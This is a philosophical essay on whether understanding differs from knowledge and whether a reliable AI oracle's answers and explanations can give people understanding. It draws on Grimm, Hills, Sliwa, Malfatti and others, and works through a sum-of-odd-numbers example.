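# Understanding Things for Oneself and Getting Answers from an AI Oracle

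## Having an answer and understanding it

Many writers in epistemology, the study of knowledge, hold that understanding why something is true takes more than knowing that it is true. In their usual example, a family comes home to a burned-down house, and the young son asks the fire chief what happened. The chief says that faulty wiring started the fire. The boy believes him, and because the chief is a reliable source, the boy now knows the cause. But he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. He could not say whether the fire would still have started with the power switched off, or whether the identical house next door is in danger. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard devised the case with a parent giving the answer, and Stephen Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* (2014) replaced the parent with a fire chief.

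The boy learned the cause through testimony, which is what philosophers call learning something because a source says or writes it. Textbooks and railway timetables count as testimony, just as witness statements do. He also deferred to the chief, meaning that he believed the answer because the chief gave it and not for reasons of his own. People do this all the time, including when they put a question to an AI oracle, an AI system that people use to answer questions and that is more reliable on them than any human. An electrician might sometimes be right to second-guess the fire chief, but a person who overrules an oracle is usually making a mistake, so anything missing when people take its word must be something other than accuracy.

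It also doesn't matter much whether the machine itself understands anything. Big Questions Online's *What Is the Difference Between Knowledge and Understanding?* described Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, as having no grasp of what made its answers correct, and added that people know some facts in the same way. The description of Watson may or may not fit later systems. But the fire chief understands wiring, and this doesn't help the boy. Likewise, a person who merely took an oracle's word would still lack whatever the boy lacks, even if the oracle understood its subject better than anyone alive.

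He lacks understanding why, which is a grasp of the reasons or causes that make a particular truth hold. Understanding a subject is wider, because it means grasping how the parts of a whole field or system depend on one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes both from a weaker sense of the word, in which saying that John understands he has to meet Harold at two o'clock means little more than that he knows it. Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, illustrates the wider kind with the New York subway. Someone may know a great deal about the subway's history and routes and still not know how it works, so they could not say how a change in one part would affect the rest.

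A person can understand a subject despite having some false beliefs about it. Copernicus thought that the Earth's orbit was a circle, but the philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that his theory was still an advance in understanding over the one it replaced. Understanding why something happened allows less error. If faulty wiring burned a house down, a neighbour who blames an arsonist does not understand why it burned down, however coherent the arson story is.

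"Grasp" is a metaphor. Grimm points out that a hand can grasp a baseball by taking hold of it, or a lever by working it, and he thinks the lever is the better model. To grasp a connection is to have a mental hold on it that lets a person use it to anticipate what would happen at one end if something changed at the other. The boy has taken hold of a sentence about wiring, but he can only repeat it.

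This distinction appears in Plato's *Meno*. A man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will arrive as surely as one who knows the way, but his opinion may not last, because he could lose confidence in the route, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* notes. Socrates says that true opinions last only once someone works out the reason they are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), several scholars now think that *episteme*, the Greek word usually translated as "knowledge", is closer to "understanding", since for Plato a person who has it sees how things fit together and does not just hold a set of truths.

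### What a person who understands can do

Alison Hills, in her paper "Understanding Why" (2016), describes the boy's shortcoming as a set of things he is unable to do. Let p be some truth and let q be the reason for it. On her account, someone who understands why p has the right beliefs, namely that p is so and that q is why, and in suitable circumstances can also do the following:

- follow an explanation of why p that somebody else gives;
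- explain why p in their own words;
- draw the conclusion that p from the information that q;
- draw a similar conclusion in a new case, from a reason that resembles q without being the same;
- given p, name q as the reason for it;
- given a new truth that resembles p, name the reason for that one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hills calls this cognitive control. The person grasps the relation between p and q well enough to reason from either one to the other, and to do the same in similar cases.

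The boy's father has this sort of control when it comes to the fire. If the chief goes on to talk about frayed insulation and sparks, the father can follow. If he hears that the cables next door are frayed as well, he will worry about that house. If he sees a scorched wall around a socket at his office, he can make a good guess at the cause. The boy has the same true belief about the wiring but can do none of these things.

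The ability to handle new cases matters most. Someone with a good memory can imitate much of the rest, as when a student memorizes an essay without understanding it, but memory does not help with a question that nobody has answered yet. It is harder to say how new the case must be. A man who understands electrical fires may not understand why burning oil flares up when someone throws water on it, but it would be odd to say that he therefore fails to understand an electrical fire in his own house. Understanding comes in degrees, as these abilities do.

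Defining understanding by what people can do also avoids relying on how they feel, which is a poor guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the psychologist Frank Keil, who found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. A person can even have a good deal of the control and still be wrong. Grimm imagines a shaman in a coffee shop who sees a woman's knee knock her table and her coffee spill, and believes that he willed the spill. His explanation fits his other beliefs, and he can follow it, put it in his own words and say what would have happened had he not willed the spill. Grimm calls this subjective understanding. Objective understanding also requires the explanation to be more or less correct, and Hills includes the same requirement when she says that q must really be the reason. An oracle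 helps a great deal with this one requirement, because anyone who accepts its account of the spill will not believe that the shaman caused it.

### A worked example: adding odd numbers

A person can have a correct answer without understanding it. Suppose someone asks an oracle what the first n odd numbers add up to and gets the answer n². This is correct, as in 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, and the person can use it to work out that the first fifty odd numbers add up to 2,500. But the answer doesn't explain why the total is always a square, and odd numbers and squares seem to have little to do with each other.

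Grimm has a simpler example of the same condition. Someone who trusts a friend or a calculator for the answer to 207 + 86 knows that it is 293, but does not see that it has to be. Telling them that it is *necessarily* 293 does not help them see this, because they can take that on trust too.

The reason for the odd-number rule fits in a small drawing. Here is a square of sixteen places, with a digit to mark the step that adds each place:

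```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

Three 2s wrap around a single 1 in an L-shape to make a square of side two. Five 3s wrap around that square, and seven 4s wrap around the result. So the odd numbers count the digits in successive Ls, and each L turns a square into the next larger one.

One more step shows that this always works. Enlarging a square of side k to side k + 1 takes k more places down the right-hand edge, k along the bottom and one in the corner. These places form an L, and they total 2k + 1, the next odd number after those already in the square. In symbols, (k + 1)² − k² = 2k + 1. Starting with a single 1 and adding one L at a time therefore gives a square of side n after n odd numbers. The drawing also shows why consecutive odd numbers differ by two, because each L has two arms and each arm is one place longer than in the L before.

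A person with the drawing in mind can also answer new questions, such as what the odd numbers from 7 to 19 add up to. Since 19 is the tenth odd number, they will see a square of side ten with the three smallest L-shapes missing from its corner. Those L-shapes, 1, 3 and 5, make a square of side three, so the sum is 100 − 9 = 91.

The drawing also gives the sum of the first n even numbers if it starts with two places side by side instead of one. Each L-shape is then one place longer, so the L-shapes have 4, 6 and 8 places, and together with the starting pair they form a rectangle with sides n and n + 1. The sum is therefore n(n + 1). For example, 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 4 × 5 = 20.

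Someone who has only the oracle's formula, and has never seen the drawing, could still answer these two questions. They could notice that the numbers from 7 to 19 are the first ten odd numbers without the first three, apply the formula twice and subtract. Each even number is one more than the odd number in the same position, and there are n of them, so their total is n² + n. Someone who reasons like this understands why the sum from 7 to 19 must be 91 *if* the formula is right, but not why the formula is right. People often reason this way from answers they took on trust, and they gain a real understanding of how their conclusions follow, even though they don't understand the answers they started from.

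The formula is no help at all only when a question depends on why it is true. One such question is which numbers add up to cubes in the way that odd numbers add up to squares. The drawing does help here, because the same idea works in three dimensions. Enlarging a cube of side k to side k + 1 means covering three faces that meet at a corner with k² blocks each, filling the three edges where the new layers meet with k blocks each, and putting one block in the corner, which takes 3k² + 3k + 1 blocks. Starting from a single block, the layers contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 blocks, and the running totals are 1, 8, 27 and 64.

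The person could also ask the oracle that question and each one after it, and every reply would be correct. Hills's account makes it fairly clear that a person who has to go back to the oracle for each new case still lacks the ability to produce the answers. The person also has to think of asking about cubes, and the drawing suggests that question.

### Whether understanding is a kind of knowledge

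Philosophers disagree more about what the boy is missing than about whether he is missing something. On the traditional view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, understanding why something happened means knowing its cause. The philosopher of science Peter Lipton defended a version of this view in which going from knowing to understanding takes more knowledge of the ordinary kind, not "superknowledge". The burned house looks like a counterexample, because the boy knows the cause. Pritchard and Hills both conclude that understanding is something other than knowledge.

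Another argument against treating understanding as a form of knowledge appeals to luck. Paulina Sliwa rejects the argument, but her paper *Understanding and Knowing* (2015) gives a good case to illustrate it. A surgeon takes a medical journal from a stack and reads that a new drug for hepatitis B works because it targets a particular protein of the virus. The report is true and the research behind it is sound, but every other journal in the stack would have misled her. Many philosophers say that luck of this kind rules out knowledge, because the surgeon could too easily have believed something false. Yet she seems to understand why the drug works. If so, a person can understand why something is true without knowing why, and understanding cannot be a form of knowledge.

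Sliwa replies that nobody talks this way. To say that the surgeon understands why the drug works but does not know why it works sounds like a contradiction, however it is phrased. She adds that this sort of luck is common and that people do not normally treat it as a bar to knowledge. For example, a detective who spots the decisive clue only because a spider happens to walk across it was lucky to find it, but she surely knows who the murderer is. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, had also resisted the argument from luck, and he has since compared understanding with knowing how to repair a computer. When people ask whether someone knows how to repair one, they care whether he can do it, and hardly at all about how he gained the ability.

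Sliwa and Grimm seem to have the stronger position on luck, although experiments on how ordinary people judge such cases have given mixed results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Luck is a side issue for someone who consults an oracle, because an oracle is reliably right. The case of the boy and the fire chief is the main difficulty for anyone who thinks that understanding is knowledge, and Grimm and Sliwa respond to it differently.

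Grimm keeps the old formula that understanding is knowledge of causes, and asks what the object of that knowledge is. He describes a father who knows that his son has hives and can hardly breathe, and that he has just eaten peanuts, but who does not connect the two. Adding the statement that the peanuts caused the reaction would not be enough for understanding, since the boy at the fire has a statement of just that form and still lacks it. Grimm argues that what a person understands is primarily the dependence itself, the way one thing in the world depends on another, rather than a statement. Someone who grasps that the coffee spilled because a knee knocked it can say what would have happened with a harder knock or none, while someone who only heard about it from a reliable friend knows the same true sentence but might not be able to say.

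Grimm bases this on an argument from the philosophers Laurence BonJour and Paul Boghossian, who took it from a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. In the dialogue, a Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but declines to draw the conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept one more premise, that if the others are true then the conclusion is true. The Tortoise accepts that too, and still does not draw the conclusion. This can go on forever, because accepting any number of statements is not the same as seeing that one follows from the rest.

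Suppose the oracle gives the formula for the sum of the odd numbers and also explains why it holds: a square of side k has k² places, adding an L of 2k + 1 places enlarges it to side k + 1, and the sizes of these L-shapes are the odd numbers in order. A person could believe every part of this on the oracle's authority and still be in the Tortoise's position. On Grimm's view, this person has an accurate description of a connection but has not yet seen the connection. Pritchard calls the proposal ingenious but rejects it, preferring to think of understanding as a kind of cognitive achievement.

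Sliwa holds a much simpler view, that understanding why something is so is knowing why it is so, and understanding it better is knowing more about it. She denies that the father and son in the burned-house case know the same things. Before the fire chief speaks, the father already knows that frayed cables give off sparks, that heaters can set curtains alight and that people sometimes burn their own houses for the insurance. So when he hears "faulty wiring", he can rule out the heater and insurance fraud, and he wonders only whether it was a broken fuse or a bad cable. The boy can rule out far less. Perhaps he learns only that nobody did it on purpose. They hear the same words but end up with different amounts of knowledge, and Sliwa thinks their difference in understanding is nothing more than this.

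But if knowing why is enough for understanding, the boy must understand why the house burned down, at least a little. Sliwa accepts this. She suggests that anyone who thinks he understands nothing is probably picturing a child who has no idea what faulty wiring is, and for whom the words could just as well mean lightning or a house that bursts into flames by itself. That child doesn't know why the house burned down either. He knows that the sentence adults told him is true, but not what it says about the fire.

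On Sliwa's view, all that an oracle's answer lacks is further facts. The formula for odd numbers doesn't include the reason it holds, so a person who has only the formula doesn't know why it is true. How much people learn from an answer also depends on the knowledge and abilities they already have. Suppose the oracle adds that each odd number is an L that enlarges a square. A listener who can picture rows of dots will learn a good deal, but someone who can't see what an L has to do with it will learn only that some sentence about L-shapes is true. Sliwa also counts it as an advantage that she can say all this without the word "grasping", which she thinks her opponents have not properly explained.

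Michele Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, replied that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, even if the way people talk suggests otherwise. The odd numbers give one reason to think that Sliwa's account is at least incomplete. Suppose a student has learned the oracle's whole explanation and knows what each clause means, but is stuck when someone asks about the even numbers. Sliwa can always point to a fact the student does not know, such as that the even numbers build a rectangle. But a person who sees how the L-shapes work did not know that fact either until the question came up. They worked it out, and would have worked out the cubes as well. This person seems to get the additional facts from understanding the rule, so it is hard to see how their understanding could consist of knowing those facts.

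Sliwa's side can partly answer this by pointing out that ordinary knowledge involves abilities too. Emily Sullivan has argued that a driver knows the traffic light is red only if she would have noticed had it been green. Kareem Khalifa likewise thinks that the abilities involved in understanding are ordinary. So the fact that understanding takes an ability does not show that it is something other than knowledge, and it may matter little whether we call it knowledge. Hills and Grimm still seem to describe the gap better, because the student needs to be able to reason further alone from the facts already learned, and another fact may not provide that ability.

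On Sliwa's view, a student with an oracle should keep asking it questions, since every good answer adds to what they know and so to what they understand. On Hills's view, a notebook full of correct answers counts for little until the student has closed it and worked out the even-numbered problems without help. Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation alone, however good, can bring a person to that point.

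## Whether an explanation can hand understanding over

Pessimists about testimony think that telling someone something cannot pass on understanding in the way that it passes on knowledge. Optimists think that it sometimes can. In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett calls pessimism the standard view in epistemology and notes that others have defended optimism in response.

Augustine argued in his dialogue *On the Teacher*, written around 389, that nobody ever teaches anybody anything by means of words. Words can only prompt pupils to look, and pupils learn when they see for themselves that what the teacher says is true. Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, argued in 1987 that Augustine was talking about understanding. The claim would be hard to believe if it were about information, since people learn dates and train times from words every day. On Burnyeat's reading, a teacher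 can pass on information, but each pupil has to do the work of appreciating it alone.

Modern pessimists say much the same. Linda Zagzebski wrote in 2008 that nobody can give another person understanding, except in the indirect sense that a good teacher can recreate the conditions that produce it and hope the student comes to understand too. Alison Hills wrote in 2009 that testimony can justify a belief but is not usually a good way to acquire understanding. *Testifying Understanding* (Boyd 2017) quotes both and argues that they are wrong.

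People in this debate can easily misunderstand one another, because an explanation can lead to understanding in different ways. It might *transmit* understanding, so that the hearer's understanding depends on the speaker's. It might *produce* understanding, so that hearing it is enough for the hearer to understand, whether or not the speaker does. Or it might only give an *occasion* for understanding, as when a chance remark prompts someone to work the matter out themselves.

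Malfatti (2021), in *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?*, uses two cases to distinguish transmitting knowledge from prompting someone to acquire it. At an airport, a stranger tells her that her flight has changed gates. She has no idea whether the stranger is reliable, so she checks the screen. She would not have looked without the stranger, but her knowledge rests on the screen. In a theatre, a pillar blocks her view of the stage, and the woman beside her whispers that Othello has just killed Desdemona. Her knowledge rests on what the woman saw, and she has no other evidence. Pessimists think that explanations can only prompt people to reach understanding themselves, as the stranger prompted her to check the screen. Malfatti thinks that explanations can also transmit understanding, as the woman in the theatre transmitted knowledge.

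### Work that only the hearer can do

The most common argument for pessimism is that understanding takes effort by the hearer. Boyd illustrates its appeal with a baseball game. The batting team has a runner on third base, close to scoring, and two outs, so one more will end its turn. When a very good hitter comes up, the pitcher deliberately throws four balls too wide to hit, which under the rules lets the hitter go to first base. A newcomer asks why, and a friend explains that this hitter could well have brought the runner home, while the next one is poor and will probably make the last out. The newcomer learns several facts from the friend, but seems to have to put them together without help.

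Boyd replies that understanding has two parts, some information and a grasp of how it connects. He accepts that nobody can give another person this grasp just by telling them. But hearers often have the relevant connections already, and then they can fit new information into them. His simplest case is the early video game Pong, which a player can explain with "move the paddle to hit the square". Anyone who can make sense of this sentence understands how to play. Other things are easy only for certain people. A boxer who has fought right-handers for years may need to hear only that a left-hander is the same except that she must counter the left. A baseball fan who doesn't realize that the next hitter is poor will understand why the pitcher threw four wide balls as soon as someone mentions it, with no more effort than it takes to learn what time the game starts.

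Duncan Pritchard would object that this is too easy to count as understanding, which he thinks requires a strong achievement, meaning a success that comes from ability and either overcomes a serious obstacle or takes a high level of skill. Boyd answers with Pritchard's own example of the golfer Tiger Woods sinking a long putt. The putt is easy for Woods but still a strong achievement, because he spent years becoming that good. The same goes for an expert who understands a new result as soon as a colleague describes it.

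Hazlett argues that effort doesn't separate understanding from knowledge. Someone who comes home to a shredded pillow and finds the dog chewing a scrap of it understands at once why the pillow is in pieces. Learning a plain fact from an expert can be hard work, because the hearer needs the right concepts and has to figure out what the expert means and judge whether to believe it.

These replies show that understanding can be effortless, but pessimists have a better argument from what happens to students. Gordon (2016), in *Social epistemology and the acquisition of understanding*, starts from the principle that if a speaker knows some fact and a hearer with no reason for doubt believes it on the speaker's word, the hearer normally knows it too. Nobody defends the same principle for understanding a subject, because it is so obviously false. Gordon remembers lectures on anomalous monism, Donald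 Davidson's theory of how the mind relates to the physical world. The professor understood the theory very well, and Gordon listened carefully and believed all of it, but understood it only after drawing several diagrams at home.

So a speaker can't guarantee understanding, even with a hearer who trusts every word. But sometimes the hearer has no work left to do, in Boyd's cases because they did it earlier. A fan who has watched hundreds of games can understand a lot from the remark about the next hitter. An AI oracle could give the same explanation to a fan and a newcomer, and only the fan might understand it. The oracle could then supply the background the newcomer lacks. This could take a long time, but Boyd's argument gives no reason to think that it must fail.

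### Whether telling can supply an ability

Hills has another reason for pessimism. If understanding consists of abilities, such as handling new cases, then nobody can acquire it just by believing what they hear, because abilities come from practice. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, compares this to football. A player on the bench can follow and believe every word of advice about penalty kicks, but has to kick the ball to learn how to score.

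Hazlett thinks that understanding produces abilities but doesn't consist of them. On his view, people can predict what a climate policy would do *because* they understand why the climate is changing. Even if he is right, this doesn't help the optimist much. An explanation that leaves a student unable to handle a new case has still failed, whether the missing ability is part of understanding or a result of it.

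His other, better reply is an example of an ability that people get from instructions alone, the chef Jacques Pépin's method for testing meat. The cook touches the tip of the index finger to the thumb and presses the muscle at the thumb's base, which then feels like rare meat. With the middle finger added it feels like medium rare, with the ring finger like medium, and with the little finger like well done. A cook who hears this can use it on the next steak. Similarly, some people who see how L-shapes of odd numbers build a square can add up the even numbers straight away, while others have to sketch a few squares first. Stephen Grimm thinks that understanding is an ability but is still an optimist. He argues that passing on understanding or know-how, like passing on a fact, is sometimes easy and sometimes hard.

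Zagzebski adds that what people understand often takes the form of a map, a diagram or a model, which a list of statements does not capture. Hazlett thinks this relies on too simple a picture of testimony, in which a speaker states something and a hearer believes it. People also show each other things, tell stories and draw comparisons. In his example, someone asks a father whether his daughter is an introvert. Instead of answering yes or no, the father says that she steals the show at dinner parties and that the same parties exhaust her, and the listener gains some understanding of what she is like. An oracle can explain in these ways too, for instance by drawing the square and asking the user what the next L will look like.

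A long course of lectures may do more than any single explanation. In *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, Greco (2018) defines understanding as systematic knowledge of how things depend on one another. He argues that schools and universities exist largely to transmit it, through what he calls extended testimony. He agrees with the pessimists that good teaching also aims to train students to produce knowledge themselves. A chemistry student runs experiments to learn how to run them, since the results are already in the textbook.

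Greco thinks the ability that nobody can simply hand over is something beyond understanding, while Hills thinks it is part of understanding. They could agree about what a given student can do and still disagree about what to call it. But the student who knows the explanation of the odd numbers and is stuck on the even ones is as much a problem for Greco as for Paulina Sliwa.

### Whether understanding can rest on trust

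Pessimists also argue that understanding doesn't rest on trust. If a person believes the formula for odd numbers only because an oracle gave it, they lose their reason to believe it if the oracle turns out to be unreliable. But someone who has seen how the L-shapes fit would still understand why the formula is true, even after learning that a faulty machine had drawn the picture by accident.

Hazlett replies by listing three features of taking something on a speaker's word. The hearer would give it up if the speaker lost credibility, can refer anyone who asks for evidence back to the speaker, and can blame the speaker if it turns out to be wrong. He thinks understanding sometimes has all three. This seems right for someone who understands why General Grant won at Vicksburg because a historian explained it. That person would have to stop relying on the explanation if the historian turned out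 to be a fraud.

The burned house example suggests that both sides are right about different parts of an explanation. The father has to take the fire chief's word that the wiring was faulty. If he found out that the chief was an impostor, he would lose his reason to think that faulty wiring caused this fire, but he would still understand how it *could* cause one. The explanation gave him the fact, but he had to grasp for himself how it could account for the fire. In mathematics, a person may be able to see every step for themselves, so nothing has to rest on trust. In history, medicine and most of science, part of an explanation usually rests on trust for as long as the person relies on it.

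People can also take the connections themselves on trust. The surgeon who read in a journal that a hepatitis drug targets a certain protein trusted the journal about that. She can still work out that the drug may stop working if the protein changes shape, so she understands something about the drug by reasoning from a connection she never checked. If pessimists required people to see every connection for themselves, they would have to conclude that hardly anyone understands anything in medicine.

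An AI oracle fits Hazlett's features fairly well. Users would drop an explanation if the oracle proved unreliable, and they can send a doubter back to it for evidence. Blame fits less clearly, because it is unclear whether anyone can sensibly blame a machine rather than the company that built it. Freiman, in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, reports that accepted theories commonly deny that a speaking machine can give testimony. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, describes Freiman's own position as a middle ground between human testimony and the output of a technological object, while Bell, in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes modelling AI systems as testifiers. This dispute affects whether an oracle can *transmit* understanding in the full sense. It matters much less to a user who wants to know why odd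 numbers add up to squares, since the drawing works the same way whether or not the oracle counts as a testifier.

### Sources that do not understand

Malfatti's 2019 paper has an example of someone who can explain what she doesn't understand. Lilith, a high-school science teacher, privately believes that global warming is natural and will reverse. When the principal wants a seminar on climate change, she reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and learns the theory thoroughly, but still doesn't believe it. She can draw inferences from it, answer questions and use it to make predictions. On a trip to the Alps, she could point to a retreating glacier and tell her students what will happen to it if emissions continue.

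Malfatti says that Lilith understands the theory of human-caused climate change but does not understand climate change itself, because she rejects the explanation she teaches. Her students trust her and don't know that she rejects it. They believe the theory as well as understanding it, so they understand climate change too. Lilith has transmitted her understanding of the theory and produced in her students an understanding of climate change that she lacks.

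Malfatti extends the story to answer a possible objection, that Lilith is only passing on what climate scientists already understood. Lilith's sister, who studies animals in southern India, reports that rat numbers there are growing fast. Lilith works out that, if the theory is true, heat and drought could have killed off the cats that used to eat the rats. If this explanation is correct and no scientist has thought of it, then when she tells her class, the students become the first people to understand why there are so many rats.

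This doesn't settle what a machine could do, because Malfatti's argument depends on the fact that Lilith understands the theory. In a 2025 article in *Social Epistemology*, Matteo Baggio asks whether AI systems that lack knowledge and understanding can still generate them for their users. He examines "counter-closure" principles, which seem to rule this out because they require a source to have knowledge or understanding already before a hearer can get it from that source. Gordon formulates one for understanding and thinks it can be challenged with cases like Lilith's.

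Such a principle is plausible for transmission, since nobody can hand over what they don't have, but much less plausible for production. A person who sees how each L enlarges the square understands why the formula holds, whether or not the source does. When an explanation includes facts that the person can't check, they need the source to be reliable about those facts, and an oracle is. So even if an oracle understands nothing, its users can come to understand things from what it tells them.

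An oracle is more likely than Lilith to offer explanations that are new to everyone. Greco distinguishes between bringing information into a community, which calls for strict checks, and distributing information the community already has, where the main concern is easy access. An oracle that explains the odd numbers is distributing information, as a textbook does. But if it explains something no human has explained before, it is bringing information in, and people can't check the explanation against a textbook or with an expert who already understands it.

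### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

A person who consults an oracle usually has some thoughts of their own about the question. Zagzebski thinks that when someone recognizes an authority, the authority's view should replace their own reasons for and against, rather than be weighed alongside them. Philosophers call this preemptionism. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) considers what it would mean for AI. The main argument for preemptionism is that if a source has a better track record than I do, I will be more accurate if I believe whatever it says than if I compromise between its view and mine.

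Suppose an oracle answers 99% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 questions they will disagree about 206 times, and the oracle will be right in 198 of those. Someone who always adopts the oracle's answer gets 990 right, while someone who overrules it in a tenth of the disagreements, with no special insight into which ones, gets about 971.

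Christoph Jäger defends a version of the rival position, that people should weigh the authority's word together with their own reasons. In the example, a person who weighs them properly will still give the oracle's answer every time, but will be less confident in it, at about 96%, when their own reasoning favors a different one. So the two policies lead to the same answers here, and considering their own reasons makes people less accurate only if they give them too much weight.

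The policies differ more in the reasons they leave a person with. Critics such as Jäger object that preemptionism tells people to stop basing their beliefs on their own reasons, even good ones, and to rely on the authority alone. Lange thinks that AI makes this worse. If a doctor replaces their own medical reasoning with a system's output that comes without an explanation, their only basis for the diagnosis is the system. He also worries that a machine's record will make it look infallible, so that users assume it has already accounted for whatever they had in mind.

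Lange proposes that people should defer to a reliable AI by default, but hold back or reconsider if

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system has plausibly not considered.

He argues that this would help experts keep their skills, since they have to stay alert for such exceptions. But the exceptions arise less often as the system improves. With an AI oracle, Lange's policy would come close to simple deference on most questions, and a user could follow it faithfully for years while thinking very little.

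His conditions are mainly about when to believe an answer, but understanding depends more on what people do with their own reasons afterwards. Say that someone thinks a heavy ball falls faster than a light one, and an oracle tells them that without air the two fall together. They could accept the new answer without changing their other beliefs, and might still assume that a heavier satellite has to travel faster to stay in the same orbit. Or they could ask what was wrong with their reasoning that gravity pulls harder on the heavy ball. The oracle can tell them that it does, but that the heavy ball is also harder to speed up, by exactly the same proportion. This explanation helps because it responds to a reason they still held.

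Preemptionism doesn't forbid this, since it is a view about what beliefs should rest on, and people can still think about a question after accepting an answer to it. But someone who stops thinking about their own reasons has less to connect an explanation to. It seems best to let the oracle settle what is true, at least in areas where it is clearly better, and to keep one's own reasons and look for where they went wrong. This is compatible with Jäger's definition of an authority as someone able and prepared to help a person reach a particular goal. By that definition, a system that only gives answers could be an authority for someone who wants true beliefs but not for someone who wants to understand.

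### When an explanation works

Malfatti (2019), in *On Understanding and Testimony*, describes understanding a fact as fitting it together with one's other beliefs. A fact puzzles people when they couldn't have expected it from what they already believe, when it contradicts something they believe, or when it is unconnected to their other beliefs and they can't infer anything from it. A good explanation changes their other beliefs until the fact fits. Because listeners start with different beliefs, the same explanation can work for one and fail for another.

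The hearer has to understand the words, and a small child may not know what "faulty wiring" means. The hearer also has to find the explanation believable. Malfatti imagines a student who is sure that Louis XVI of France had absolute power, and who learns that he was beheaded because a regular trial condemned him. The student can now see why he died but is puzzled, since a king with absolute power should be above the courts. In another of her cases, someone learns that a cheerful friend is in hospital because she tried to kill herself. The explanation is true, but it makes no sense to them until they find out that she had been taking antidepressants and realize that she may not have been happy at all. In both cases the hearer has to give up or revise an old belief, and the speaker may have to help them work out which one.

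Malfatti concludes that good explainers are sensitive to what their listeners already believe. Gordon adds that speakers can help by doing more than stating facts. For example, they can ask questions or remove whatever is blocking a person who already has all the right beliefs. An oracle has an advantage over a book here, because it can ask what the user thinks and try again. In *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, Malfatti (2025) accordingly considers a teacher's skills and virtues, as well as their knowledge, to assess whether ChatGPT is or could be a good teacher.

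False explanations can fit too, so fit isn't enough. Malfatti describes a beginner in astronomy puzzled that planets sometimes seem to move backwards. Someone tells her that they travel in small circles while also circling the Earth. This explanation removes the puzzle completely, but it is wrong. Malfatti suggests that people guard against such mistakes by testing their beliefs against experience and against what others think, especially experts. An oracle's reliability also helps, but if it knows more than every expert, the experts may be unable to check its newest explanations.

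Some true explanations are no use to the person who hears them. Malfatti takes an example from Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers in which an angel tells Isaac Newton in a dream that gravity is not a force but an effect of curved space-time. Newton is religious and believes the angel without hesitation. But he lacks the concepts and mathematics to use this explanation, and it contradicts much of what he has good reason to think, so his understanding of gravity does not improve at all.

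Newton lacked the necessary geometry, which mathematicians worked out in the nineteenth century. University students now learn it in a few years, so the angel could have taught it to him given enough time. An explanation would be beyond everyone only if its concepts took longer than a human lifetime to learn, or if no human mind could form them. It is hard to say whether any such explanations exist.

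Length is a more ordinary obstacle. Suppose the true explanation of something has a million simple steps, none much more important than the rest. At ten seconds a step, a person reading eight hours a day would need about 347 days to read it. They could check that any step was correct, but by the end they would have forgotten nearly all of the steps and couldn't say what would change if step 400,000 had been different.

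In a case like this, the oracle could offer a shorter explanation that isn't quite true. Catherine Elgin points out that scientists do this all the time. For example, they model a gas as molecules that have no size and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, but the model helps people understand how pressure, volume and temperature depend on each other in real gases. Scientists can check the model against real gases to see where it goes wrong. A person who gets a simplified version of a million-step explanation can understand the pattern in it and reason from it, but they have to take the oracle's word that it leaves out nothing important.

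## What understanding is worth, and whether it must be earned

Following an explanation usually takes longer than reading an answer, so people who have an AI oracle must decide whether understanding is worth the extra time. One practical reason to want understanding is that a person who grasps how things depend on one another can predict and control them. Grimm, in *The Value of Understanding*, thinks this explains much of our interest in understanding. But an oracle can make the predictions too. A homeowner who asks it whether the cables next door are dangerous gets the right answer whether or not she understands wiring. If understanding is still well worth having when a reliable source is always available, it probably has final value, meaning value for its own sake.

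Philosophers who list the things that make a life go well often include understanding or something like it. James Griffin's list, as Grimm reports it, contains understanding, accomplishment, pleasure and deep personal relations. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure as typical entries. The lists nearly match, but Bradford's has knowledge where Griffin's has understanding. The boy whose house burned down knows that faulty wiring caused the fire, but he still lacks the understanding on Griffin's list. Both lists also include achievement as a separate entry, which suggests that understanding and achievement are different goods.

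Including understanding on a list of valuable things doesn't explain why it belongs there. An argument that understanding is worth more than knowledge also has to compare the two on the same subject. Grimm points out that understanding why a feather fell one way and not another is not obviously worth more than knowing that God exists, if God does exist. It is more plausible that understanding why a house burned down is worth more than merely knowing that the wiring caused the fire.

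### Order, openness and achievement

Jonathan Kvanvig argued in a 2003 book that knowledge is worth no more than some of its parts are on their own. He thought understanding was different, partly because of its internal order. In a passage that Grimm quotes, he describes understanding as a grasp of how the pieces of information in a subject connect with and explain one another.

Order alone can't be what matters, because false beliefs can be orderly too, as in doctors' neat old theory that black bile made people melancholy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Kvanvig's argument from curiosity. He argues that curiosity drives ordinary thinking, and that whatever people need to pursue to think normally is valuable for that reason. People satisfy their curiosity, he argues, by seeing how the pieces of a subject fit together, which is why an "aha" moment can properly end an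 inquiry.

Grimm wonders whether this is backwards, since people may want to make sense of things because doing so is good. He also notes that believers in astrology have "aha" moments and would do better to keep an open mind. He proposes that understanding mirrors the world more deeply than a belief held on trust does. A student who accepts on a teacher's word that force equals mass times acceleration has a true belief about how the world works, but a student who grasps how a change in one quantity changes the others has a mind organized in the same way as the thing it is about. This proposal keeps the order in thinking that Kvanvig values, but requires that order to match the world.

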